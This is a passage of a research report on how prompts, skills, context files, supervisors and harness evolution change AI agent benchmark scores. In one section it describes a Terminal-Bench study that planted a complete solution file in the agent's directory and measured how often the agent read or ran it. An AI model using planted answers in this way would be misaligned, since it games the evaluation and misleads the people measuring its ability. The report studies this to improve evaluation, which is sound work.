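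OpenAI separately reports a 4% gain from prompting GPT-4.1 to plan explicitly. GPT-4.1 doesn't reason privately before answering, so the prompt gave it a chance to think in writing. Reasoning models already have that chance, which is a good reason not to expect the same gain from later models.

The guide also prints the full prompt behind OpenAI's best score, which does more than encourage effort. The prompt gives the model two facts about the task: the problem can definitely be solved without the internet, and hidden tests exist. It also describes insufficient testing as the "NUMBER ONE failure mode" on such tasks. Because that is a diagnosis, the prompt as a whole belongs at level 4, and the 55% doesn't measure the effect of encouragement alone.

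### More directive prompts on Terminal-Bench

A better test changes only the prompt and publishes every score. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) did this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, on the 80 tasks of Terminal-Bench. In this benchmark, an agent types commands into a Linux terminal to do jobs such as processing data or configuring a server. The agent attempted each task ten times with each of five prompts.

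One addition told the agent to begin by understanding its file system and tools. The other prompts built on that text. One told the agent to be curious and not to assume that the instructions described the best approach. Another told it to compare each command's result with what it had expected, and another told it that it "must investigate every file" it discovered before starting the main task.

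In separate runs, the researchers also left a complete solution, solution.sh, in the agent's working directory and recorded how often the agent read or ran it. The task counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Text added to the base prompt | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once in ten attempts | Runs that used the planted solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.00% | 53 of 80 | 23.12% |
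| Explore first | 41.38% | 52 of 80 | 29.25% |
| Explore first and be curious | 42.37% | 56 of 80 | 30.12% |
| Explore first and reflect after each command | 42.88% | 57 of 80 | 30.63% |
| Explore first and investigate every file | 44.50% | 54 of 80 | 37.12% |

The instruction to investigate every file helped most, adding a modest 4.5 points to the success rate. Chance may account for part of that gain, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be a little too high. If the 800 runs for each prompt were independent, the standard error of the difference between two prompts would be about 2.5 points. Using the same tasks for every prompt makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the 1.4 points from the basic exploration text could still easily be noise.

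The base prompt also contained coaching. It told the agent to finish the job without asking for help, and to write its final response only when absolutely certain that it had succeeded. The experiment therefore measures what advice about method adds to a prompt that already demands effort, but it can't show how much that demand contributed.

With the order to investigate every file, the agent succeeded in 36 more runs than with the base prompt, but the column of tasks solved at least once rose by only one. The instruction seems mainly to have made the agent more reliable on tasks it could already solve some of the time. One would expect this pattern if the prompt drew out an existing ability, although a difference of one task is too small to prove much.

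The planted solutions show how weakly a model may follow an instruction. Even when told to investigate every file, the agent came across solution.sh in about 81% of runs and used it in only 37%. To check whether the agent suspected a trap, the researchers had another model classify the runs in which it saw the file but didn't use it. That model found no cases of suspicion, and in half of those runs the agent's reasoning never mentioned the file. An evaluator who adds an instruction and sees no improvement should therefore check whether the model followed it before concluding that the requested behaviour doesn't help.

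Engländer and colleagues then sent the agent a message when it first saw the planted file, asking only whether anything it had observed might be relevant to the task. Use of the file rose from 37.12% to 53.33%, and success in these runs rose from 55.88% to 60.00%. The wording of the message is ordinary level 2 advice, but its timing was also a form of coaching, because only somebody who knew where the solution was could have sent it at that moment.

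The reflection result is harder to interpret because the reflection prompt printed in the paper also contains the instruction to investigate every file. If the researchers ran it as printed, adding the reflection text to the best prompt reduced success from 44.50% to 42.88% and use of the planted solution from 37.12% to 30.63%. The long paragraph about checking each command may have drawn attention away from the shorter instruction about files.

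Instructions to explore also helped slightly on other benchmarks. The same model's score rose from 40.53% to 42.46% on AppWorld, where an agent does everyday tasks through simulated apps, and from 46.40% to 50.80% on SWE-bench Verified. All these gains are much smaller than the effect of the model's reasoning setting, which controls how much it thinks before acting. With the most directive prompt, Engländer and colleagues measured Terminal-Bench success rates of 18.8% at low reasoning, 27.5% at medium and 44.5% at high.

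### Planning and reflection don't always help

Newer results suggest that planning and checking help less reliably than developers often assume. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), in which coding agents extend their own programs in stages, compared a plain prompt with one that required a written plan before any code. The plan lowered the benchmark's strict pass rate by 3.6 percentage points on average, but raised the pass rate on the core tests by 0.8 points.

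A different prompt in the same study listed bad habits to avoid, such as needless code and over-engineering. Compared with the plain prompt, it reduced verbosity by 27.5% for GPT-5.4 and 35.6% for GPT-5.5, but lowered the strict pass rate by 2.4 points on average. Whether it helped therefore depends on whether the evaluator cares more about tidy code or about passing the tests. Each of the two prompts raised costs by about 12%.

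OpenAI's 4% gain from planning and the loss on *SlopCodeBench* come from different tasks, so we can't conclude that planning used to help and now hurts. Still, the shift from gain to loss is consistent with a difference between the models. GPT-4.1 had no private reasoning, whereas the GPT-5 series reasons before it acts and may gain little from having to write a separate plan.

Pei and colleagues tested general reflection directly by having a model reflect after every action GPT-5-mini took on SWE-bench Verified. The score rose from 54.2% to 54.8%. On 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, a similar step raised the score from 15% to 16% but more than doubled the number of calls to the models.

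Their own system, SCOPE, did much better, with 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified and 36% on the same 100 questions. In SCOPE, a model reads the agent's log while the agent works and writes short guidelines that are added to its prompt for later steps. One guideline, "Define all variables in code snippets", looks like level 2 advice, but the model wrote it after seeing a coding error. The contrast suggests that telling an agent to reflect helps much less than giving it the results of reflection done for it, even by another model.

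The best amount of effort can also vary with the task. SCOPE tested two versions of its guideline writer, one favouring efficiency and the other thoroughness. When a website blocked access, for example, the efficient version learned to hand the job to another agent at once, while the thorough version learned to look for an archived copy. On GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require several tools, the efficient version scored 44.85% and the thorough version 46.06%. The thorough version did better on medium-difficulty questions, scoring 47.67% against 40.70%. The efficient version did better on the hardest questions, scoring 26.92% against 11.54%, but the difference was only seven correct answers against three.

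### Where the advice sits in the prompt

A developer can put general advice in the system prompt or in the user prompt, which carries the immediate request. Pei and colleagues compared these two placements and two mixtures of them on GAIA. The split version put lasting guidelines in the system prompt and guidelines for the current task in the user prompt. The hybrid version put saved guidelines in the system prompt and newly written ones in the user prompt. A question counted as solved if either of two runs got it right.

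| Placement of guidelines | Questions solved | Errors | Times an agent hit its step limit | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidelines | 32.73% | 1,714 | 255 | 9,824 |
| System prompt | 46.06% | 1,461 | 227 | 7,430 |
| User prompt | 41.21% | 1,000 | 130 | 7,408 |
| Split | 35.76% | 1,204 | 141 | 7,319 |
| Hybrid | 43.64% | 1,109 | 139 | 6,620 |

With guidelines in the user prompt, the agent made far fewer errors but also solved fewer questions. Pei and colleagues suggest that the cause is over-compliance. In their view, the model treats advice in the user prompt as a direct order, follows it too literally and stops before exploring enough, whereas it treats advice in the system prompt as background.

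This hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. The user-prompt agents hit the step limit less often, but they took almost exactly as many steps in total as the system-prompt agents, which would be surprising if they were giving up early. SCOPE also writes its guidelines during the run, so the experiment compares the same procedure in different positions, with somewhat different advice in each.

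The system prompt and user prompt versions differ by eight questions out of 165, while the split and hybrid versions, which are quite similar, differ by thirteen. Either small details of placement matter a great deal or the results are very noisy. The safest conclusion seems to be that evaluators should keep the placement fixed when comparing prompts and report where they put the text.

### Emphatic wording and long prompts

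Developers used to write important instructions in capitals because older models often neglected a tool or stopped checking their work. A sentence beginning "CRITICAL: You MUST" made this less likely. When a newer model follows instructions more closely, the same sentence can make it overuse the tool or check its work more than it needs to.

In documentation quoted in *Anthropic explicitly recommends reducing imperative enforcement language for newer models* (2026), Anthropic warned that a prompt written to stop an older model from neglecting a tool may make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use it when they don't need it. It explained that these models respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier ones did. For example, an agent told that it "MUST" search the documentation before answering might run a search before adding two numbers. If each search uses part of a limited budget, the emphasis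 lowers the agent's score. Anthropic recommended that developers "dial back any aggressive language".

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* similarly recommends keeping words like "ALWAYS", "NEVER" and "must" for rules with no exceptions, such as safety rules and required output fields. For matters of judgement, such as whether to search again, it recommends giving the model a rule for deciding. One of its example rules is to check after each result whether the model can now answer the request with useful evidence, and to answer if it can.

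Advice about effort has changed direction too. In 2025, Anthropic published a sample instruction that encouraged Claude to use its entire output context on a long task, and OpenAI's sample prompt for GPT-4.1 included an instruction to test code "many times". OpenAI now suggests explicit stopping conditions for GPT-5.5. Its advice for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted by the website Tabbit, is to complete the required checks and then repeat or broaden them only if something new justifies it. Agents stopping too soon used to be developers' main worry, but they now also have to worry about agents that keep working for no benefit.

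Having too many instructions can also cause problems. They may contradict one another, and a model may follow some at the expense of others. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 tends to follow whichever of two conflicting instructions is nearer the end of the prompt, so adding a line at the bottom can cancel one at the top. Pei and colleagues feared that a growing list would dilute the agent's attention, so they limited SCOPE to ten lasting guidelines per subject area and had a model merge or remove the rest. Adding this clean-up raised the GAIA score from 44.24% to 46.06%, a gain of three questions, which is too small to show that overload had been a serious problem.

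There is stronger evidence that many instructions become unnecessary. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. It saw "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations. The removed text evidently added little to those scores, though it may have served purposes that coding tests don't measure, such as shaping how the agent speaks to users. The result also doesn't show that the long prompt did harm.

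OpenAI advises developers moving to GPT-5.5 to start again from the smallest prompt that works, because detailed steps written for earlier models can add noise and narrow the model's search for a solution. It publishes no scores to support this, so the advice is best read as OpenAI's experience with its own model. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* covers sixteen current models and begins with advice specific to individual ones, which is some evidence that a single prompt fits them all poorly.

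Reusing a prompt can therefore make a new model's improvement look too small. Suppose an evaluator tunes a prompt on an old model, filling it with capitals and compulsory steps, and then gives the same prompt to a new model. The comparison may be unfair even though both models receive identical instructions, because the prompt corrects the old model's faults and may give the new one faults it didn't have.

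### How much difference to expect

When researchers added only general advice and published scores with and without it, the average effects ranged from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 4.5. Larger gains, such as those from PaperBench's forced persistence and OpenAI's three reminders, came with other changes or lack a published baseline. A few points may still swap two models on a leaderboard, particularly if the advice helps one and hurts the other. A careful evaluator would therefore run every model with and without the advice.

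Measuring the difference between two prompts reliably takes more runs than many benchmarks provide. For a model that succeeds about 40% of the time, a gain of four percentage points equals two standard errors only with roughly 1,200 independent runs of each prompt. On an 80-task benchmark, that means 15 attempts per task with each prompt. To learn whether the gain carries over to other work, the evaluator would also need new tasks.

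## Instructions that carry task knowledge

General advice rarely moved a score by more than a few points. Text that contains facts about the domain (level 3 on the scale of guidance) or a strategy for a benchmark (level 4) can change scores much more, because an expert or a stronger model has already studied the tasks and worked out which rules matter and where attempts go wrong. The agent then only has to notice when the text applies, follow it and adapt it to the task.

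Putting task knowledge in the instructions saves the most work when many tasks share a structure. Suppose fifty tasks use files from the same laboratory instrument, which records a missing reading as −999. An agent that isn't told this has to discover it in every task, and might instead average the −999s into its answer. One sentence in the instructions could prevent all of those errors. If enough of a model's failures are like this, a cheap model with good instructions might do as well as a more capable model without them.

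### A place to think and advice on what to think about

In March 2025, Anthropic published a small test that separates general help from domain advice. It ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the airline cases of τ-bench with and without a "think" tool, which only lets the model write down its thoughts between actions. The model handled about 35% of cases without the tool and about 40% with it. When the prompt also included worked examples of how to think about airline requests, it handled nearly 60%.

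The examples showed the model which checks to make. For a cancellation, it should check whether the booking is less than 24 hours old and, if not, look at the ticket class and insurance. The policy document already contained the airline's rules, so the examples were mostly level 4 advice on applying them. Most of the gain appeared only when Anthropic added the examples. But Anthropic didn't test them without the tool, so we can't tell whether the model needed both.

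### Skills written by experts

Developers now often package task knowledge as "skills", folders of instructions that an agent can open when it needs them, sometimes with scripts and reference files. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skills help on 87 tasks, from analysing laboratory data to detecting network intrusions. The study tested 18 combinations of model and harness, aiming for three attempts at each task with expert-written skills and three without. With skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved.

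A skill had to teach how to solve a class of problems, not give the answer to one of them. An automated check rejected any skill that contained a task's filenames, its expected output or numbers specific to its solution. Contributors also had to draw on existing public material or their own expertise instead of writing for the benchmark.

The table shows some of the models that Li and colleagues ran in the same harness, OpenHands. The last column divides each model's gain by the share of attempts it failed without skills.

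| Model | Without skills | With skills | Gain as a share of earlier failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 67.3% | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7% | 54.1% | 15.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 32.7% | 58.4% | 38.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% | 34.9% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.9% |

GLM 5.1 with skills did better than GPT-5.5 without them, so written guidance can substitute for a stronger model. But with the same skills, GPT-5.5 moved back ahead by about 9 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained the least, although it had the most room to improve. Using an expert's procedure takes some ability, which a weak enough model may lack.

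The average gain of 16.6 points probably overstates how much skills would help on an arbitrary task, because Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Rejecting those tasks is reasonable if the aim is to compare skills or agents.

Some of the help may also belong in the task itself. The ten tasks with the largest gains improved by an average of 67 points. Li and colleagues found that the skills for these tasks contained things like scripts with sensible defaults, notes on quirks of the data, and the file formats that the scoring program requires. If a task's instructions leave out a required format and the agent can't discover it, the format counts as part of the task under the deletion test. The baseline is then unfairly hard, and a skill that states the format only corrects this.

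More guidance wasn't always better. Compact skills added 19.0 points, while comprehensive documentation added 0.7. A long manual makes the agent search for the few lines it needs. Tasks with one skill gained 18.0 points and those with two or three gained 19.0, but tasks with four or more gained 10.1. These figures for the number of skills come from different tasks, so they don't prove that removing a skill would help.

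Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. In the logs, Li and colleagues saw skills steer agents away from simpler methods that would have worked, or towards software they couldn't debug. The procedures were correct in principle, but the skills included no guidance on when not to use them.

An agent also has to open the right skill. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested this on 84 of the same tasks. In one condition, the agent had to load every expert skill. In others, it chose what to load, with or without irrelevant skills mixed in. Performance was substantially worse when the agent chose from a mix that included irrelevant skills than when it had to load every expert skill, even though the expert skills were available in every condition. Li and colleagues found that finding the right skill usually wasn't what limited their agents, but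 they didn't add irrelevant skills to make it harder.

### Skills that agents write for themselves

To see whether models could do without the experts, Li and colleagues had three agents write their own skills and then attempt the tasks with only those. Their pass rates were lower than with no skills, by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Expert skills had raised the same agents' scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

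These losses are much larger than in an earlier release of the benchmark, where self-written skills lowered scores by 1.3 points on average, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of the field. The results aren't directly comparable because the models differed, and *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) documents changes to the task set and the wording of some tasks between versions. Agents did not benefit on average from writing their own skills in either release.

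The logs show that agents sometimes never opened the skills they had written, and that writing them took effort away from the task. Some skills also contained confidently stated mistakes. Only these mistakes are evidence that the models lacked the experts' knowledge, and the study doesn't report how much of the loss they caused.

### Instructions that tell an agent what it can find out

More than 60,000 public software projects now have a file called AGENTS.md, which describes the code and contains instructions for agents working on it. Companies that make coding agents recommend including one. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help.

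They ran four coding agents on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, whose projects have no such files, and on 138 new tasks from 12 less-known projects whose developers had written one. Each agent attempted every task once without a file and once with a model-generated file. The agents also attempted each new task once with the developers' file.

| File | Change in success, SWE-bench Lite | Change in success, new tasks | Change in cost |
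|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | −0.5 points | −2 points | +20% and +23% |
| Written by developers | not applicable | +2.4 points | up to +19% |

None of the changes in success is statistically significant, so the study does not show whether the files raise or lower success. Developers' files did significantly better than model-written ones on the new tasks. Model-written files also increased cost by well more than chance would explain. However, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) mentions another study in which such files made OpenAI's Codex agents more efficient, so the effect on cost may depend on the files and how the harness presents them.

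The agents did follow the instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with less than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the cost. But the overviews of the code didn't help them reach the relevant files sooner.

These files helped much less than expert skills, most likely because an agent can find most of their contents by looking around the project. A capable coding agent will list the directories anyway, so a description of them saves it little work. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that developers include only information that an agent needs and that the project's other documentation doesn't contain, such as an unusual convention.

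Their test also measures only whether the finished code passes. A developer who wants agents to follow the house style might pay 20% more for a file that has no effect on the pass rate. A model had also rewritten the descriptions of the new tasks to make them precise, which may have removed some of the confusion that a good file would otherwise prevent.

### Strong models coaching weaker ones

An expert's time is expensive, so it would help if a strong model could write the guidance. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models build harnesses for weaker ones. The tasks were 3,900 questions about what people believe and want. A typical question is where a character will look for an object that someone moved while she was out of the room.

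The strong model, called the builder, received 195 sample questions with their answers and a way to call the weaker model, the target. It could write a harness of prompts, code or both, but the target's weights stayed fixed. After testing a draft on the sample, the builder read the mistakes, revised the harness and tested it again, usually about five times in all. The researchers then ran the finished harness on the full set.

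The study comprised 72 runs, 57 of which had GPT-5.4-mini as the target. On its own, GPT-5.4-mini answered 48.8% of the questions correctly. All 57 harnesses improved its score, to an average of 76.3%. The best, which GPT-5.5 built, reached 91.2%, slightly below the 93.9% achieved with a harness that researchers had designed by hand. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% without a harness, so adding a harness helped more, on average, than switching to the larger model.

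The sample questions appear to be among the 3,900 but make up only 5% of them, so this overlap can explain at most a small part of the gain.

#### How much came from prompts and how much from code?

Qian and colleagues don't split the gain into a part from prompt text and a part from code. For 18 runs, however, they report the share of questions that code or fixed rules answered without the target. It averages about 60%. These are some of the runs:

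| Builder | Answered by code or rules | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, extra-high effort | 100% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.5, best run | 86% | 91.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46% | 87.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, medium effort | 31% | 79.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, medium effort | 10% | 66.4% |

When code or rules answered every question, GPT-5.4-mini contributed almost nothing, and the 87.9% was the score of a program that Opus 4.7 had written. Across the 18 runs, those with a larger share of answers from code tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.72). Harnesses made only of prompts gave smaller gains, but the gains varied less because a single error in a rule can make hundreds of answers wrong.

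Prompts did contribute something. The run in which code answered only 10% of the questions still beat the baseline by 17.6 points. That gain isn't a clean estimate of the effect of advice, because it includes help with the answer format, which every harness enforced. Harnesses that made the target reason step by step averaged 76.5%, against 75.8% for those that didn't. Harnesses that explicitly addressed whether a question asked for the most or the least likely answer did 9 points better than the rest. These are only correlations, but they fit the pattern that specific knowledge of the questions helps more than general advice.

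One set of questions, BigToM, was especially easy to turn into code because the text usually reveals whether a character saw something change, and that often settles the answer. GPT-5.5's harnesses scored 100% on it. Qian and colleagues don't regard this as cheating, because spotting the pattern is part of the builder's skill. That is fair if the test is meant to measure the builder, but a perfect score from a harness that does the reasoning in code is very weak evidence that GPT-5.4-mini can reason about beliefs.

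#### The target as its own builder, and a stronger target

GPT-5.4-mini also built harnesses for itself and reached 68.1% on average, a gain of 19.3 points, so a good part of the improvement didn't require a stronger model. Self-written skills failed in SkillsBench, but feedback may explain the difference. Here the model had 195 correct answers and could test its drafts, whereas the agents in SkillsBench wrote their skills before finding out whether they worked.

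With the same five builders, GPT-5.4-mini improved by 26.2 points and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the stronger target, improved by 11.0. But Gemini started at 76.1%, so it had less room to improve. As a share of the questions each target originally got wrong, the gains were similar, at 51% for GPT-5.4-mini and 46% for Gemini. This result alone therefore doesn't show that a stronger model needs less guidance.

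The risk of harm did increase. Across the 20 combinations of builder and question set for each target, GPT-5.4-mini never scored below its baseline, while Gemini scored below its own in nine. When a model already answers most questions correctly, an additional rule can fix few errors but could make many correct answers wrong.

### Notes that arrive during the run

Guidance written in advance can't reflect what an agent has just done. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) added a supervisor that watches an agent search Wikipedia and occasionally sends it a note. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that tends to keep searching for something it has already found. The supervisor was Qwen3-8B, a somewhat stronger model.

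After each step, the supervisor quickly judges whether the agent's next action is likely to affect the outcome much. If so, it reasons at length and writes a note of one to three sentences, which the agent sees for one action only. The supervisor is instructed to be concrete, for example by naming "the exact search query to run". Such a note is a hint for a single task, or level 5, although the supervisor doesn't know the answer and sees only what the agent sees.

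The untrained supervisor helped very little. The researchers then trained it, changing only its weights, by reinforcement learning that favoured notes leading to better final answers. Across seven sets of questions, training increased the gain from notes from 1.60 to 6.77 points when another model judged whether the answers were correct. On the paper's main metric, word overlap with the reference answer, the gain rose from 1.84 to 6.66 points. The trained supervisor sent about one note per question. When it intervened as often as possible, the gain rose to 17.11 points.

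The same agent thus gained about four times as much from a better-trained supervisor's advice. The timing of the advice also seems to matter. When the supervisor instead wrote one plan at the start, the agent gained about 1 point before the supervisor was trained and about 3 points afterward.

The notes also helped agents from other developers that weren't used in training. One based on Llama 3.1 8B gained 15.78 points. This suggests that the supervisor learned to correct common search mistakes and not just the quirks of one model. However, Shen and colleagues don't report how well the supervisor would do if it searched on its own. If it would score much higher than the agent, the notes may pass on the supervisor's own solution one step at a time.

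Bad notes can hurt performance. In a team of five agents, an untrained supervisor that intervened whenever one agent passed work to another lowered the average score by 7.14 points and more than doubled the number of steps. After training, a supervisor intervening at the same points raised the score by 5.34 points.

### Evolved guidance or more retries?

Developers can automate the whole cycle of running an agent, reading its failures and rewriting its instructions. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues introduced GEPA, a well-known method for doing this with prompts, in 2025. A model reads records of the agent's attempts, explains what went wrong and proposes a new prompt. GEPA keeps several prompts that each do best on some of the examples and combines the lessons they contain. Agrawal and colleagues reported that it beat a common form of reinforcement learning by up to 20% while using up to 35 times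 fewer runs.

Similar methods revise the entire harness, including its tools and memory. They run the agent on the same tasks repeatedly, which also gives it more chances to succeed by luck. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, point out that earlier studies hadn't compared harness evolution with simply retrying at the same cost. Those studies had also reported results on the same benchmarks whose tests had guided the search.

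Wang and colleagues ran the comparison on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with up to five attempts per task. The figures are averages over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

| Use of the five attempts | Success without access to the tests | Solved at least once, with access to the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Revise the previous attempt each time | 69.3% | 87.1% |
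| Evolve one harness for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Revise the harness separately for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

When no tests were available, a single attempt with the original harness succeeded 68.2% of the time. Evolving a shared harness did slightly worse than that, while making five independent attempts and letting the model choose the best did about 4 points better. Each experiment had only two runs, so the small gaps in the table may be noise, but evolving a shared harness came last in both columns.

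Retries add runs to every new task, though, while developing guidance adds them only once. Trying five harnesses on 45 training tasks takes 225 runs. Making five attempts at each future task instead of one adds four runs per task. If the guidance improves success as much as the retries do, it therefore requires fewer runs overall after about 57 tasks.

In this case, evolving the harness didn't improve success on new tasks. Wang and colleagues evolved a harness on 45 tasks, chose the best version on another 10 and tested whether it transferred to the remaining 34. The average success rate on those 34 was 63.2% both before and after. The result covers only one method of harness evolution on one benchmark. They didn't test GEPA, so it doesn't show that GEPA's gains came from repeated attempts.

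On ARC-AGI-3, revising the harness for each game worked far better. Wang and colleagues started from a harness other researchers had designed for visual games and let the agent write its own notes, skills and tools while it played. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5% on the 25 public games, compared with 43.3% when it could only revise its play. GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 21.1% to 38.2%. Memory accounted for about half of Opus 4.8's gain, and the agent's own skills and tools for the rest.

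Both models reached 100% on TR87, the game that Claude Opus 4.6 had been able to play only with the Duke harness. Without the freedom to change the harness, Opus 4.8 had scored 0.6% and Terra 11.8%. On BP35, where the Duke harness made no difference, neither got beyond 9%. (The researchers kept each agent's best score from the whole run, so these figures aren't comparable with ARC Prize's official results.)

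Wang and colleagues suggest that these games leave more room for improvement than Terminal-Bench, are less familiar to the models and give feedback after every move. The knowledge also comes from a different source than in the other cases in this section. A note such as "the patrol turns at the wall" would be a level 5 hint if a person had put it in the prompt, but an agent that writes it after watching the patrol has discovered it itself, which is the kind of discovery ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure. The usual worry about outside help applies only to the starting harness.

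### When the algorithm isn't enough

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, used the Tower of Hanoi to test whether a model reliably succeeds when given a complete procedure. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A short algorithm solves it for any number of disks, but the shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

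"The Illusion of Thinking" tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and required them to write out every move. The models solved small towers, but their accuracy fell to zero as the number of disks grew. When the prompt included the algorithm, they still failed at about the same number of disks. Since the prompt had supplied the strategy, the difficulty lay in carrying it out.

Even a very low error rate is enough to produce this result. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it solves a tower of n disks with this probability:

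p^(2ⁿ − 1)

Solving the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes at least 1,023 moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time completes the puzzle in about 36% of attempts. At 99% accuracy, it succeeds about once in 29,000 attempts. Knowing the algorithm helps a model choose its next move, but it doesn't necessarily stop the model from losing track of a disk on move 600.

Alex Lawsen objected in a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), that the test confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out every move. Listing the moves for a large enough tower takes more text than the models were allowed to produce, and some models wrote that they were stopping to avoid a very long answer. When he asked for a short program that would print the moves, models could write one.

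The objection is right about the largest towers but probably doesn't explain the failures on smaller ones. The models could produce up to 64,000 tokens. At roughly ten tokens a move, the solution for ten disks takes about 10,000 tokens, and the one for thirteen takes about 82,000. A model that failed at ten disks therefore had room to write the answer, unless it had used most of its tokens for thinking.

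Lawsen's version also tests a different skill, because a model can write the program if it knows the algorithm, but to list a thousand moves it must also apply the algorithm without a mistake. Which skill matters depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. An agent with a code interpreter can write the program and run it, so its accuracy at listing the moves itself is irrelevant for most practical purposes.

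Later models can also carry out much longer procedures unaided. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models the plan and all the facts for a very simple task, keeping a running total of numbers looked up in a list. GPT-5 did this for more than 1,000 steps, about as many as it takes to solve a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. Earlier models that answered without first reasoning failed after a handful of steps. This suggests that the same written procedure can be useless to one model and sufficient for another, although adding numbers isn't the same as moving disks.

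## Measuring how much guidance a model needs

If the same written procedure is useless to one model and sufficient for another, how much help a model needs is worth measuring. Most of the experiments so far fixed the prompt and counted how many tasks the agent solved. An evaluator can also fix the task and add guidance until the agent solves it. The lowest level of guidance that works is the model's minimum guidance level for that task.

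### Counting hints

Psychologists had this idea long before anyone tested language models. In *Mind in Society*, a collection published in English in 1978, the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky describes two hypothetical ten-year-olds who both score at the level of a typical eight-year-old on an ordinary test. With an adult's help, one can solve problems meant for twelve-year-olds, while the other gets only as far as problems for nine-year-olds. Vygotsky called the distance between what a child can do alone and with help the "zone of proximal development".

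In the 1980s, the American psychologists Joseph Campione and Ann Brown turned this into a procedure called graduated prompting. A child who was stuck on a puzzle first got a very general hint, then more specific ones in a fixed order, until the hints more or less gave the solution. The score was the number of hints the child needed. Campione and Brown also counted the hints children needed on similar new puzzles, to see whether the children could apply what they had learned.

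Language models are easier to test this way than children in one respect. A model normally starts each run with an empty conversation, so it doesn't remember earlier hints as a child would. An evaluator can therefore test every level separately, in any order, and as often as the budget allows. For the same reason, the number of hints a model needs doesn't measure how fast it learns, unless its harness lets it remember earlier runs.

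### A formula for the help required

An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026), in *STaD*, gave this quantity a formula. They call it the minimum scaffolding level, using "scaffolding" as teachers do, for temporary support, and not as a word for a harness. A "teacher" model splits a question into K steps and works out the result of each. It then writes K − 1 easier versions of the question, where version j already contains the results of the first j steps. The minimum scaffolding level is:

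k = min { j : Cons(pⱼ, a) = 1 and Cons(pᵢ, a) = 0 for every i < j }

Here a is the correct final answer, and pⱼ is the tested model's answer to version j. Cons compares them and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. So k is the smallest number of solved steps that gets the model to the right answer. (The second condition only spells out what "smallest" means.)

If the model solves the original question alone, k = 0. If it fails even with K − 1 steps done for it, k = −1. The −1 is only a label for "never solved", so including it in an average would make the unsolved tasks look like the easiest ones.

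One of the test questions asks how many half-hour meetings two people could hold if they must start on the hour or half hour. Brandon is free from 11:00 to 12:30 and from 2:30 to 4:30, and Levi is free from 9:00 to 11:30 and from 4:30 to 5:00. The model must give its answer as JSON, a structured text format that programs can read. The teacher splits this into four steps, which gives three easier versions:

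| k | What the prompt has already worked out | What is left for the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | All four steps |
| 1 | Both are free only from 11:00 to 11:30 | List the start times, count them, write the JSON |
| 2 | The only possible start is 11:00 | Count it, write the JSON |
| 3 | There is one possible meeting | Write the JSON |

Even k = 1 is a level 5 hint on this report's scale of guidance, because it gives part of the solution to a particular task.

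An and colleagues tested six small models on questions about time and on two sets of mathematics problems. The table covers 61 of the time questions, which all needed the same five steps, mostly converting units and adding or subtracting durations. The counts are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Model | Solved alone | Solved with help | Never solved | Mean k when help worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
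| Qwen2.5 3B | 28 | 32 | 1 | 1.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41 | 20 | 0 | 1.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 19 | 36 | 3.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 36 | 17 | 3.44 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 6 | 36 | 19 | 3.19 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 13 | 48 | 0 | 1.97 |

Llama 3B and Granite 2B each solved six questions without help. With help, Granite solved 36 more and Llama only 19 more, a difference similar to the one between Vygotsky's two children.

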